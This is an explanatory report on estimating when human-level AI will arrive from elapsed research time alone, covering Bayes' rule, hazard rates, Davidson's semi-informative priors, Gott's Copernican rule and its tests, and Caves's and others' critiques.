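# Copernican and other uninformative priors for estimating when human-level AI arrives

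## The question and the basic terms

Most forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human abilities start from what current systems can do, how fast they improve, and how much computing power they need. A smaller group of methods uses only how long people have been trying, how much effort has gone in, and how often comparable projects succeed. The oldest is the rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's Copernican argument assumes that we are not observing a process at any special point in its history. Both try to start from a probability that assumes almost nothing, which statisticians call an uninformative prior. A third approach, by the researcher Tom Davidson, adds some general knowledge about how hard ambitious research projects tend to be.

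Davidson (2021) posed the question as a thought experiment in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. A person goes into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Once a year, this person learns how many researchers worked on AI, how much computing power they used, and whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). No one has so far. The person hears nothing about chess programs, chatbots or what the researchers themselves expect. What probability should the person give to AGI arriving by some later year?

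Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, supplied the basic intuition in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). If people had tried and failed to build such AI for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would seem unlikely. But they have tried for only a few decades, so the coming decades may account for a large share of all the effort made up to that point, and the problem may still turn out to be fairly easy. Expressing this intuition as a number requires some terms from probability theory. The number is a reasonable degree of belief, as Davidson stresses, not an objective chance like that of a radioactive atom decaying in a given period.

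### Learning from failure

A prior is the probability someone holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. A posterior is the probability that person holds afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

In words: a hypothesis gains credibility to the extent that it made the evidence more likely than one would otherwise have expected.

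An example from Davidson illustrates the rule. Someone flips a fair coin out of sight and wires up a red button according to the result. Each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound if the coin landed heads and a 1% chance if it landed tails. Before the first press, the probability of heads is 50%, and the probability of a pop is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 1% = 40.5%.

The first press makes no sound. A heads button stays silent 20% of the time and a tails button 99% of the time, so the overall probability of silence is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 99% = 59.5%. Bayes' rule gives heads a posterior probability of (0.5 × 20%) / 59.5%, or about 17%. That lowers the chance of a pop on the second press to about 14%. If the second press is silent too, the chance for the third falls to about 4%. The chance falls because the observer grows more confident that this is a tails button, although the button itself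 has not changed.

The isolated person is in a similar position. Heads stands for a world where AGI is fairly easy to build, tails for a world where it is very hard, and each press for a year of research. A year without AGI is likely in the hard world and less likely in the easy one.

The word "prior" can mislead here, because the isolated person has already updated on decades of failure. Strictly speaking, the answer is a posterior, as Davidson acknowledges. It is a prior only in the sense that the person has not yet updated on any other evidence.

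### Hazard rate, and two different questions about the same year

The hazard rate of an event is the chance that it happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. With the button, the interval is one press. The hazard rate differs from the chance that an observer would have given, at the very beginning, to the first pop coming on that particular press:

| Press | Probability of heads just before it | Chance that the first pop comes here, judged before any press | Chance of a pop here, given silence so far (hazard rate) |
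|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Second | 16.8% | 8.5% | 14.3% |
| Third | 3.9% | 2.1% | 4.1% |

The third column lists unconditional probabilities. The fourth lists conditional probabilities, which are the unconditional ones divided by the chance that the event has not happened earlier (for example, 8.5% / 59.5% = 14.3%).

The unconditional probability that AGI arrives in 2030 is the probability a forecaster in 1956 should have assigned to that year. The conditional probability is the one a forecaster should assign on the first day of 2030 if AGI still does not exist. The unconditional probability is lower because the 1956 forecaster also had to assign some probability to earlier years, which by 2030 would have passed without AGI.

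The chance that AGI arrives in a given decade can be much higher once we know that it hasn't arrived earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate were known to be 1% a year. The chance of getting through 70 years without AGI would be 0.99^70, or 49.5%, and the chance of arrival within any ten years, given none before, would be 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. A forecaster in 1956 should therefore have given the decade from 2027 to 2036 a 4.7% chance, which is 49.5% of 9.6%. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, a forecaster at that point should give the same decade 9.6%, which is the figure anyone deciding what to do now needs.

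The isolated person does not know the hazard rate, so each failure should lower their estimate of it, as each silent press did. If they knew the rate, 70 years of failure would give them no reason to revise it. The methods differ mainly on how high the estimate should start and how fast it should fall. Davidson considers it common sense that the chance of success in the 501st year of sustained effort, after 500 years of failure, should be lower than the chance in the 51st year, after 50.

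### What would count as arrival

This report uses "human-level AI" as a general term, though individual authors mean more specific things by it. Davidson defines AGI as a computer program, or a collection of programs, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Many narrower systems working together would meet this definition. The cost condition excludes a system that matches every expert at ten times the expert's salary.

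Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change society or economic growth about as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition leaves open which human abilities the system has. Karnofsky focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He regards AGI as including that ability, so the ability cannot arrive later than AGI and must be at least as likely by any given date. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) instead sets the threshold at AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

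Companies also have their own definitions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites OpenAI's definition, autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and Microsoft's description of AI that matches human performance at all tasks. AI could easily meet one of these definitions years before the other. Neither specifies whether AI is compared with the best human at each task, an average person or someone picked at random.

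The wording of a survey question can seem to change forecasts of human-level AI considerably. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for their predictions. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for the automation of every occupation until 2116. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. This seems doubtful because the survey asked when occupations could be automated, whether or not employers went ahead. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. Part of the gap probably comes from the difference in wording.

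*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ widely in education, culture and access to tools, and that humans are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense. This may well be a sound objection to a theory of intelligence, but a forecast needs only an event that observers can recognise as having happened or not. Ord's comparison with a cloud on a mountainside is helpful here. Hikers planning in the valley can usefully talk about the moment when they will be inside the cloud, but once the mist starts to thicken around them, they can no longer say exactly when they entered it.

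This vagueness harms these methods more than most because their main evidence is a yes-or-no fact, that human-level AI has not arrived. Some people now dispute that fact. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued current systems already count as AGI.

A rule that uses only elapsed time must give the same probability to every unmet goal with the same start date, however difficult the goal is. If researchers began work on a household robot and on a machine superior to all of humanity in the same year, and had neither today, the rule would give both the same probability. Davidson's approach can give them different probabilities because its inputs include a judgement about difficulty. But Davidson concedes that such judgements are subjective and may not respond to small changes in the goal's definition.

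### The evidence left out, and why

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised a distinction between two ways of forecasting. A forecaster taking the inside view reasons from the details of the case. For AI, they might list the problems researchers still have to solve and estimate how long each will take. A forecaster taking the outside view sets the details aside and looks at how similar cases turned out. A group of past cases similar enough to supply a success rate is called a reference class.

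The isolated person has only the outside view. Davidson includes in it that a serious scientific field has pursued AGI since 1956, that science and engineering have produced many powerful technologies over the last few centuries, that AGI would have a massive effect on society, and that most relevant experts think AGI is possible in principle, as well as how fast the number of researchers and the computing power have grown. The Copernican argument and the rule of succession, in their simplest forms, use only the start date and the fact that nobody has succeeded.

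The exclusions cover everything AI systems have achieved, any extrapolation of their progress, comparisons between AI and the brain, estimates of the computation AGI would need, and researchers' opinions about dates. They rule out even a cautious remark such as "today's systems are too far from AGI for it to arrive next year." The isolated person also may not know the measurements or forecasts in surveys such as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). When that survey opened in April 2026, the longest software tasks that an AI model could complete with 80% success were those that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

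The distinction between admissible and inadmissible evidence is not perfectly clear. Experts' belief that AGI is possible is admissible, but their beliefs about when it will arrive are not. Davidson also anticipates the objection that an observer in 1956 could have taken AI for a short-lived fad within computer science. Treating it as a serious field from the start uses some hindsight.

One reason to ignore so much information on purpose is to get a starting point. Inside-view forecasts depend on hard judgement calls, and a forecaster can be wrong about which steps AGI requires. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy therefore presents the outside view as a first estimate, to be adjusted up or down using inside-view evidence. Keeping the two separate also guards against double counting, which happens when a forecaster lets recent AI progress influence the prior and then updates on the same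 progress.

The other reason is to find out how much evidence a claim about AI needs. Karnofsky says that people often find predictions of transformative AI this century too wild to accept without extremely good arguments. He suspects that this reaction usually rests on some simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim improbable. For example, when a founder says that a new company will be the next Google, the listener thinks of the vast number of start-ups that were not. The low success rate determines how strong a case the founder has to make that this company is different.

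Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence needed to move from a prior probability to a different one. Suppose the prior probability of human-level AI within some period is 1 in 1,000. To raise it to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 999 times as likely if human-level AI is coming in that period as if it is not. With a prior of 1 in 10, evidence 9 times as likely is enough. A sceptic who accepts the prior of 1 in 10 but puts the probability at 1 in 1,000 also needs evidence, which must be 111 times as likely if human-level AI is not coming in that period as if it is.

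An uninformative prior is useful only while the evidence it excludes is itself uncertain. Davidson gives the example of the next iPhone, whose release date needs no prior once Apple has announced it. Such a prior also adds little when there would be clear signs long before a project was finished, as with a large settlement on Mars.

### Dates for the worked examples

All worked examples use the same dates, except those that discuss an author's original calculation. They assume that AI research began in 1956 and that human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, after 70 years of effort. They give the probability that it arrives within the next ten years, by the end of 2036. Davidson's own calculations also end in 2036, but they start from the end of 2020, after 64 years of failure, and look 16 years ahead. His published figures are therefore not directly comparable with ten-year ones.

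## The Copernican argument and the dates it gives for AI

The simplest way to turn 70 years without success into a probability uses no other information. J. Richard Gott thought of it in 1969, on a summer holiday before he began graduate study in astrophysics. *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997), a *New Scientist* article, describes how he stood at the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. He had no special knowledge of East–West relations, but he also had no reason to think he was seeing the Wall at a special time, since he had not timed his visit to its construction or demolition.

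So Gott reasoned that there was a 50% chance his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over, and its future would be three times as long as its past. At the end, three quarters would be over, and its future would be a third as long as its past. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, in November 1989.

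Gott published the method in *Nature* in May 1993, as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. Copernicus had argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and astronomers later generalised this into the principle that our location is unlikely to be special. Gott applied the principle to our location in time. He also raised the confidence level from 50% to 95%, the usual standard in science. He was mainly concerned with the human species, and from its age of about 200,000 years he concluded that it would probably last at least another 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million.

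### Deriving Gott's rule

The argument has three steps:

1. The process has a beginning, which we can date, and an end, which we cannot.
2. We observe the process at a random moment between the two (the random-moment assumption).
3. The fraction of the process that has already elapsed is therefore equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

Call the age of the process t and the unknown time remaining N. The whole process lasts t + N years, so the elapsed fraction is t/(t + N). The process lasts at least n more years if N is n or more, which is the same as saying that the elapsed fraction is t/(t + n) or less. By the third step, the chance that the fraction is at or below any given value is that value itself. This gives Gott's rule:

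P(at least n more years) = t/(t + n)

P(ends within n years) = 1 − t/(t + n) = n/(t + n)

The eight-year-old Wall had an 8/32, or 25%, chance of lasting at least 24 more years. It also had a 25% chance of falling within two and two-thirds years, which leaves a 50% chance that it would fall between those two times.

For a 95% interval, Gott cut off the first and last 2.5% (one fortieth) of the process. If one fortieth has elapsed, 39 fortieths remain, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. If 39 fortieths have elapsed, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. The rule thus gives a 95% chance that the remaining time is between 1/39 of the age and 39 times the age.

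Critics dispute the second step for many processes, and some deny that the third still holds once the observer knows the age.

### AI research after 70 years

For AI, the process is the wait for human-level AI, which began in 1956 and will end when such a system arrives. With t = 70, Gott's rule gives:

- a 10/80, or 12.5%, chance of arrival within 10 years
- a 30/100, or 30%, chance within 30 years
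- a 70/140, or 50%, chance within 70 years
- a 95% interval from about 1.8 years to 2,730 years, that is, from late 2028 to about the year 4756.

The first step of the argument assumes that the wait will end, which it won't if human-level AI turns out to be impossible. The wait could also end without human-level AI arriving. Gott (2007) wrote in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that the end comes when the thing under observation ceases to exist or when nobody is left to observe it, whichever happens first. Strictly, the 12.5% covers every way the wait could end by 2036, including human extinction, so the chance of arrival alone should be somewhat lower.

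The forecast also recedes as time passes:

| Forecast made at the end of | Years elapsed | Chance of arrival within ten years | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 10 | 50% | 1976 |
| 1986 | 30 | 25% | 2016 |
| 2006 | 50 | 16.7% | 2056 |
| 2026 | 70 | 12.5% | 2096 |
| 2036, if there is still no human-level AI | 80 | 11.1% | 2116 |

Each year without success adds a year to the median wait and so moves the median date two years later. The chance of arrival within the next year also falls, from 1/11 at the end of 1966 to 1/71 at the end of 2026.

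A forecaster who used the rule at the end of 1966 would have put the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026 at 60/70, or 86%. A defender of the rule can fairly reply that some people must live near the beginning of any long process, and that the rule will mislead them. But nobody in 2026 can tell from the elapsed time alone whether they are one of those people.

Waits that lengthen with age are also studied in other fields, where the pattern is called Lindy's law. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) uses it to study how long signals from alien technology might last. The paper shows that if something's expected remaining life is always the same multiple of its age, its lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution, a long-tailed power law in which the probability density for a total duration T falls as 1/T raised to some power greater than 2. Under Gott's rule the power is exactly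 2. Very long waits are then likely enough to make the average wait infinite, so only the median and other percentiles are useful.

### When the clock starts

The elapsed time is the only input, so the estimate depends heavily on the start date. A forecaster could start in 1945, when engineers completed the first general-purpose electronic computer, on the grounds that people could then begin to take machine intelligence seriously. The forecaster could instead start around 2000, if that is when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. On that view, earlier researchers had no chance of success, so their failures are not evidence of how hard the remaining problem is.

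| Start date | Years elapsed by the end of 2026 | Chance by the end of 2036 | Chance by the end of 2056 | 50% chance by | 95% interval for the remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 81 | 11.0% | 27.0% | 2107 | 2.1 to 3,159 years |
| 1956 | 70 | 12.5% | 30.0% | 2096 | 1.8 to 2,730 years |
| 2000 | 26 | 27.8% | 53.6% | 2052 | 8 months to 1,014 years |

Moving the start date from 1956 to 1945 hardly changes the estimate, but moving it to 2000 more than doubles the chance that human-level AI arrives in the next decade. Choosing 2000 also relies on an estimate of how much computing power human-level AI needs, an inside-view judgement that the method is supposed to avoid.

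Much earlier start dates make the probability of AI arriving soon tiny. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer used a related argument against claims that AI is about to transform the world. He said we should doubt that our own lifetimes happen to contain the most important period of human existence. A reply, Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, puts a 100-year lifetime at about 0.033% of the 300,000 years deBoer allows for our species. Starting Gott's clock 300,000 years ago would give human-level AI about a 1 in 30,000 chance of arriving in the next decade. But for nearly all of that time nobody was trying to build AI, so its length is poor evidence about how hard the task is.

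### Turchin's calculations for AI

The researcher Alexey Turchin has applied Gott's rule to AI several times. In a 2015 forum post, *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, he argued that Gott's method is reasonable for AI because building it is such a unique task that ordinary priors cannot predict its date. Counting from 1950, he gave AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2080 and a 95% chance of arriving within 1,300 years. (The exact figure for 95% is 19 times the 65 years elapsed, or 1,235 years.) He called this a "rather vague prediction" with which few people would disagree.

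In 2018 he started from 1956 instead. Since 62 years had passed, the rule gave a 50% chance within the next 62, which again meant by 2080. He then spread the 50% evenly over the period, for a chance of about 0.8% a year. This misreads the rule. The annual chance should start at 1/63, or 1.6%, and fall to 0.8% only at the end of the 62 years.

Turchin's *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021), an update of a paper he wrote in 2018, gives a third version. It counts from 1951, and the 67 years elapsed by 2018 put the 50% date at 2085. Turchin found this surprisingly close to the median of about 2062 in an earlier survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The median for all tasks fell to 2047 in the group's 2023 survey, while Turchin's start date now gives 2101, so the rough agreement in 2018 looks like a coincidence.

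Adjusting for the growth of AI research brought the 50% date forward to 2020 in the post and to about 2025 in the paper. Turchin described the exercise in the paper as "just a speculation".

He stated in the 2015 post that he was assuming AI is possible and that he had applied the Copernican principle correctly. For the version adjusted for growth, he also assumed that the growth would continue. He conceded that his moment of observation was not really random, since he could not have made the calculation before Gott's method became known.

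Several readers of the post objected. One proposed changing the conclusion to say that the growth of AI research will stop by some date, whether because researchers succeed, find good reason to think AI impossible, lose interest or run out of resources. Turchin agreed that extinction belonged on the list. This correction seems right, and it also applies to the version that counts only years, because AI research could end without producing human-level AI. The process could instead be defined as "the wait for human-level AI", which ends in success by definition, but then the argument assumes that success will come.

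Another reader doubted that the method works for things that do not yet exist, and asked whether we should expect, with 75% probability, that someone will have solved the problems of the EmDrive by 2057. The EmDrive is a proposed spacecraft engine that would produce thrust without expelling anything, which would violate the conservation of momentum. Turchin answered that the method should work where people are making a clear effort to create something physically possible. This restriction is sensible, but it relies on outside knowledge about the goal. If forecasters may use physics to exclude the EmDrive, it is hard to see why they may not use other knowledge about difficulty to raise or lower the figure for AI.

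A third reader asked whether the argument was "just a nerdy version of numerology". Gwern (2025) expressed the same suspicion in a parody, *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument*. The doomsday argument, which is related to Gott's, uses the number of people who have already lived to predict when humanity will end. Gwern counted 44 mentions of it in the 16 years since the forum LessWrong was founded, and applied Gott's formula to those mentions. The formula predicts that they will stop around 2041, which supposedly shows that AI is a long way off. The parody works because the formula can be applied to any process with a start date, and the arithmetic doesn't distinguish a sensible choice of process from a silly one.

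### How Gott tested the rule

On the day his *Nature* paper appeared, Gott looked up the 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway and phoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been open. By his 2007 paper, 40 had closed, all within his 95% limits. The play *Marisol* had been open 7 days and ran for 10 more. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been open 24 days and ran for another 765, not far below its upper limit of 936. By 2016, 42 had closed and two were still running, according to a news article that readers discussed in *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017).

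Gott also tested the formula on the 313 heads of state and government who held office on the same day. By July 2003 it had been right about 295 of them and wrong about 17, with one undecided. Its success rate among the decided cases was 94.55%, almost exactly the rate it predicts.

Gott made some of the single predictions, and people who borrowed his formula made others. Three mathematicians made the one about the British Conservative government. The journalist James Glanz reported the predictions about the Soviet Union and the Chicago White Sox baseball team in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (2000).

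| Prediction | Age at the time | 95% interval for the remaining time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the Soviet Union (from 1977) | 55 years | 17 months to 2,145 years | 14 years |
| Conservatives lose power in Britain (from 1993) | 14 years | 4.3 months to 546 years | 3.6 years |
| White Sox win the World Series again (from 1996) | 79 years | 2 to about 3,080 years | 9 years |
| New record one-day fall in the Dow Jones share index (from 1999) | 723 days | 18 days to 77 years | 6 months |

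All of these came true, but few failures would be expected with intervals this wide, since the upper limit is 1,521 times the lower one. The physicist Carlton Caves argued in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that anyone could write down a similarly wide interval and have the same success. He thought a better check was how much probability the rule gives to very long futures. By the end of November 1999 the musical *Cats* had run for 6,263 days, and Gott's rule gave it a 20% chance of lasting at least another 68.6 years. It closed within ten months. One closure cannot refute a 20% probability, but Caves argued that nobody who knew how theatres work would have put the figure anywhere near that high.

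Gott's prediction about the Berlin Wall is even weaker evidence. He gave it a 50% chance of being right, so its success is about as informative as correctly calling one coin toss. He also wrote up the method only after the Wall had fallen, and a failed prediction might never have led to a paper.

The tests on whole groups are better, because Gott fixed the group in advance and counted the failures. But they do not show that the formula works for a case whose age we know. Caves explained in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that the rule is correct as a statement about a whole collection of processes in progress, with 2.5% of them in the first 2.5% of their lives and 50% in the first half. Counting every show or every leader on an arbitrary day tests that statement. The formula should be right for close to 95% of the group even if it does badly for processes that are very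 young or very old.

Caves illustrated this with the ages of 24 dogs that belonged to members of his university department. Six of the dogs were over ten years old. Gott's rule gives each dog a 50% chance of living to twice its present age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of these six that it would not live that long, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, replying that the formula should succeed for 22 to 24 of the 24 dogs and that choosing the oldest made them special. Both were right about the dogs, but AI research is one process with a known age, so a forecaster who applies the rule to it is like someone betting on a particular dog.

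A bet on an old dog is easy because we know how long dogs live. Gott accepts that such knowledge improves a forecast. For Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the *Nature* paper appeared, the formula gave between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295, and adding the constitutional rules narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton served another 2,795 days. Gott recommends his formula mainly for cases like the human species, where no record of comparable lifetimes exists. He also excludes occasions we attend because they are special, so a wedding guest should not use the formula to predict how long the marriage will last.

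Most of these tests also concern how long something that already exists will last, whereas forecasting human-level AI means estimating when something will happen for the first time. The White Sox and Dow Jones predictions are the nearest parallels, but the White Sox had won the World Series and the index had set record falls before, so forecasters and the public already knew these events were possible.

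The published success rates also don't test the figure that matters most here, the 12.5% chance that a process aged 70 will end within ten years. Ten years is a seventh of 70, and Gott's rule gives any process a one-in-eight chance of ending within a seventh of its current age. About five or six of the 44 shows should therefore have closed that quickly. *The Will Rogers Follies* did: it had been open for 757 days at the time of Gott's survey and closed 101 days later. Counting all such early closings would test the 12.5% much more sharply than counting the shows that stayed within a factor of 39.

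## Whether we observe AI research at a random moment

Gott's rule gives human-level AI a 12.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 because it treats the present as a moment drawn uniformly at random from the whole history of AI research. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2000) and a 2008 paper with the same main title, the physicist Carlton Caves accepted this reasoning for an observer who knows only that a process is under way. He argued that it fails once the observer also knows the process's age, as everyone who forecasts AI this way does.

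### What the age changes

One of Caves's examples is a prisoner whose captors say that they will start a 30-minute timer at some point in the next 24 hours, and that poison gas will fill the room when it runs out. They drug the prisoner, who wakes to hear the timer ticking. As long as the prisoner cannot see the dial, every moment in the 30 minutes is equally likely to be the present one, as Gott assumes. Then the prisoner sees that the timer has been running for 20 minutes, so exactly ten remain. Gott's rule, however, gives a two-thirds chance that at least ten minutes remain and a 50% chance that at least 20 do.

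Gott's rule holds for a whole collection of processes of varying length if their start dates are evenly spread, because half of those that will last 100 years are in the first half of their lives, as are half of those that will last 1,000. But among only the processes that are 70 years old, the share in the first half of their lives depends on how common long and short durations are, and the random-moment assumption gives no information about that.

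To show how badly the rule can fail at particular ages, Caves in 2008 imagined a baseball fan who uses it to predict how long people will live. The fan tells the parents of a one-month-old that their baby has a 2.5% chance of dying before tomorrow's game, and tells a 60-year-old neighbour that he has a 50% chance of living to 120.

By Gott's probabilities, the six bets on old dogs that he declined would have earned him $3,000 on average, with an 11% chance of an overall loss. When Caves contacted the owners in 2008, all six dogs had died before reaching twice their age at the time of the offer, so Gott would have lost $6,000. It is much harder to judge whether 70 years is old for a project like AI research than whether a dog is old.

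### The only prior that gives Gott's rule

Caves's correction can be written in one line. Let Q(t) be the chance, judged at the outset, that the process lasts at least t years. Learning that it has reached age t rules out every shorter duration and leaves the relative weights of the longer ones unchanged, so

P(at least n more years, given age t) = Q(t + n) / Q(t).

The random-moment assumption does not appear in this formula, but Caves also gave a longer derivation that starts from that assumption. A visitor who arrives at a random time finds a process under way with probability proportional to its total duration T, so the prior weight of each duration is multiplied by T. For a process of duration T that is under way, the chance of finding it at any particular age is proportional to 1/T. The two factors cancel, leaving the original prior with durations shorter than the observed age removed.

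Gott's rule says that the same probability is t/(t + n). The two formulas agree at every age only if

(t + n) × Q(t + n) = t × Q(t)

for every t and n. The product t × Q(t) must then be a constant, which means that Q(t) falls as 1/t. The prior density over total durations is the rate at which Q falls, and the rate at which 1/t falls is 1/t². Gott's rule therefore holds for a process of known age only if the prior over total durations falls as one over the duration squared.

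Other priors give quite different forecasts for AI after 70 years without success:

| Prior over the total wait T, held in 1956 | Chance of arrival by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 500 years | 2.3% |
| Falls as 1/T² (Gott's rule) | 12.5% |
| Constant hazard rate, average wait 60 years | 15.4% |
| Falls as 1/T³ | 23.4% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 years | 33.3% |

Nothing in the random-moment assumption favours one row over another.

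Gott did defend his rule with a different prior. In *Nature* in 1994 he endorsed a derivation by P. Buch, one of his critics, that starts from the Jeffreys prior, which falls as 1/T. Multiplying it by the 1/T chance of observing a given age produces 1/T². Caves objected that this leaves out the greater chance of coming across a long process. The derivation works only if the Jeffreys prior describes processes that someone has found in progress, rather than all processes. For AI, either version that works gives 12.5%, so the dispute matters only to whether anyone has reason to hold such a prior.

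The 1/T² prior describes a process with no typical lifetime. Its hazard rate at age t is 1/t, so AI research that is 70 years old has a hazard rate of 1 in 70 per year, which would fall to 1 in 700 after 700 years. Caves accepts Gott's rule as the best available bet when a forecaster cannot identify any relevant time scale. He thinks such cases are rare, especially for human institutions, whose staff and supporters turn over within a generation.

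In baseball, Gott's rule and a model that gives every team an equal chance each year differ far more over long periods than over short ones. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had gone 79 years without winning the World Series. Gott's rule gave them a 9/88, or 10%, chance of winning within the next nine. Caves calculated that if each of 30 teams had an equal chance every year, their chance was 1 − (29/30)^9, or 26%. The White Sox won in 2005, the ninth year. That outcome is about 2.6 times as likely under equal chances, which is only mild evidence for them. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won since 1908, and Gott's rule gave them a 50% chance of failing for another 99 years, while equal chances gave 3.5%. Caves claimed only that players and owners change often enough to make another century of failure unlikely, not that equal chances were exactly right.

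Gott's rule seems to suit AI research better than a baseball team. The field's funders and researchers also change every few decades, but this affects how long the field survives more than how hard its goal is. In 1956 nobody had a good reason to think that the problem would take about 50 years rather than 5 or 500. But a prior with no time scale is extreme. When the field is 70 years old, such a prior gives a 1% chance that the whole effort will take more than 7,000 years, and anyone who finds that much too high or too low has a view about the time scale. Caves adds that forecasters usually learn more from watching how a process develops than from any prior.

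### Forecasting from age alone

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland defend Gott's basic idea. They imagine a visitor to a geyser park who knows nothing about how long geysers erupt. A sign beside one geyser says that it has been shooting for ten minutes, and a sign beside another says that it has been shooting for years. Without the signs, the visitor would expect both eruptions to last equally long, but once the visitor has read them, it seems natural to expect the older one to last longer. The visitor would also be much more surprised to see the older one stop within the next few minutes.

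Monton and Kierland also thought Caves was uncharitable to read Gott's rule as universal. A lecturer who passes a colleague's class knows when it will finish and doesn't need the rule, as Gott would agree. This answers the timer and atom examples in Caves's 2000 paper, since in both cases the observer knows how long such things last. It is a weaker defence of Gott's actual practice, because he applied the rule to Broadway shows, governments and himself, and the lifetimes of comparable cases were available for all of these.

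The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that the random-moment assumption is an empirical claim, which nobody should accept without evidence. He advised anyone with no data to "go out and get some". Monton and Kierland replied that data may be impossible to get or may arrive too late. They added that people who know nothing about geysers still find it natural to be surprised when an ancient one stops. They conceded that withholding judgement, as Sober does, would not be irrational.

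The geysers support a weaker conclusion than Gott's rule. We should expect the older geyser to last longer under any prior that makes the hazard rate fall with age, and 1/T² is only one of many such priors. The isolated person in Davidson's thought experiment reasons similarly when they take each year of failure as evidence that AGI is harder to build. So the age of AI research can be evidence about how much longer AGI will take, even if the 12.5% estimate is wrong.

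Monton and Kierland justified the Jeffreys prior with an argument by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which they considered the strongest available. Jaynes argued that someone who knows nothing about a duration should make the same forecast whether they arrive on a Monday or a Tuesday, and whether they measure time in minutes or years, once the units are converted. The Jeffreys prior meets both conditions. Monton and Kierland found Gott's own justification circular, because he supported the prior on the grounds that it agrees with the Copernican principle.

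Jaynes's conditions describe complete ignorance of scale, which few people have about a research project. The Jeffreys prior gives equal weight to a total duration between one and ten seconds and one between one and ten decades, but someone who knew only that a project was under way would find the second range much more plausible.

Another objection is that ignorance does not justify any particular set of probabilities. Steven Goodman replied to Gott in a letter to *Nature*, *Future prospects discussed* (1994). A reader commenting on Crooked Timber's *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007) credited the letter with the point that an ignorant person is in no position to say an event is exactly as likely to happen as not. The reader added that "even-handedness for its own sake cannot solve the problem of ignorance." This seems right as a warning, but a forecaster who has to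 act must still choose some number. That number also depends on what the forecaster is even-handed about, since treating all years alike can give a very different answer for AI than treating all people alike.

### Moments or people

Gott assumed his visit to the Berlin Wall came at a random moment. The abstract of *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* instead assumes that "you are a random intelligent observer". The two assumptions agree only if the number of observers stays constant. If it grows, most observers live near the end of the process, even though that period makes up less than half of its duration.

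Suppose that the number of new observers grows by a fraction r each year and has done so for a long time. The total number so far, C, then grows at almost the same rate, and after n more years it will be C × (1 + r)^n. Gott's rule applied to observers in place of years says that the process has a C/C′ chance of continuing until the total reaches C′. Therefore

P(ends within n years) = 1 − C / [C × (1 + r)^n] = 1 − 1/(1 + r)^n.

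At any growth rate, the chance that the process has ended by the time the total has doubled is 1 − 1/2, or 50%.

Davidson uses a growth rate of 11.4% a year for the number of AI papers. If each paper counts as one observer, the total doubles about every 6.4 years and grows by a factor of 2.94 in ten years. The chance of human-level AI by the end of 2036 is then 1 − 1/2.94, or 66%.

Counting everyone alive since AI research began in 1956 gives an intermediate figure. The world's population has grown from about 2.8 billion to about 8.3 billion in that time, for a total of roughly 380 billion person-years. The next ten years will add about 86 billion.

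| What the forecaster samples evenly | Chance of arrival by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| Years since 1956 | 12.5% |
| Years lived by everyone since 1956 | about 18% |
| AI papers, growing at 11.4% a year | 66% |

All three calculations assume that we are typical, so typicality cannot settle which is right. The forecaster has to decide whether success depends more on the time passed or on the amount of work done. That requires a judgment about how research progresses, so the resulting prior is no longer uninformative. An average of 12.5% and 66% would depend on the weights chosen.

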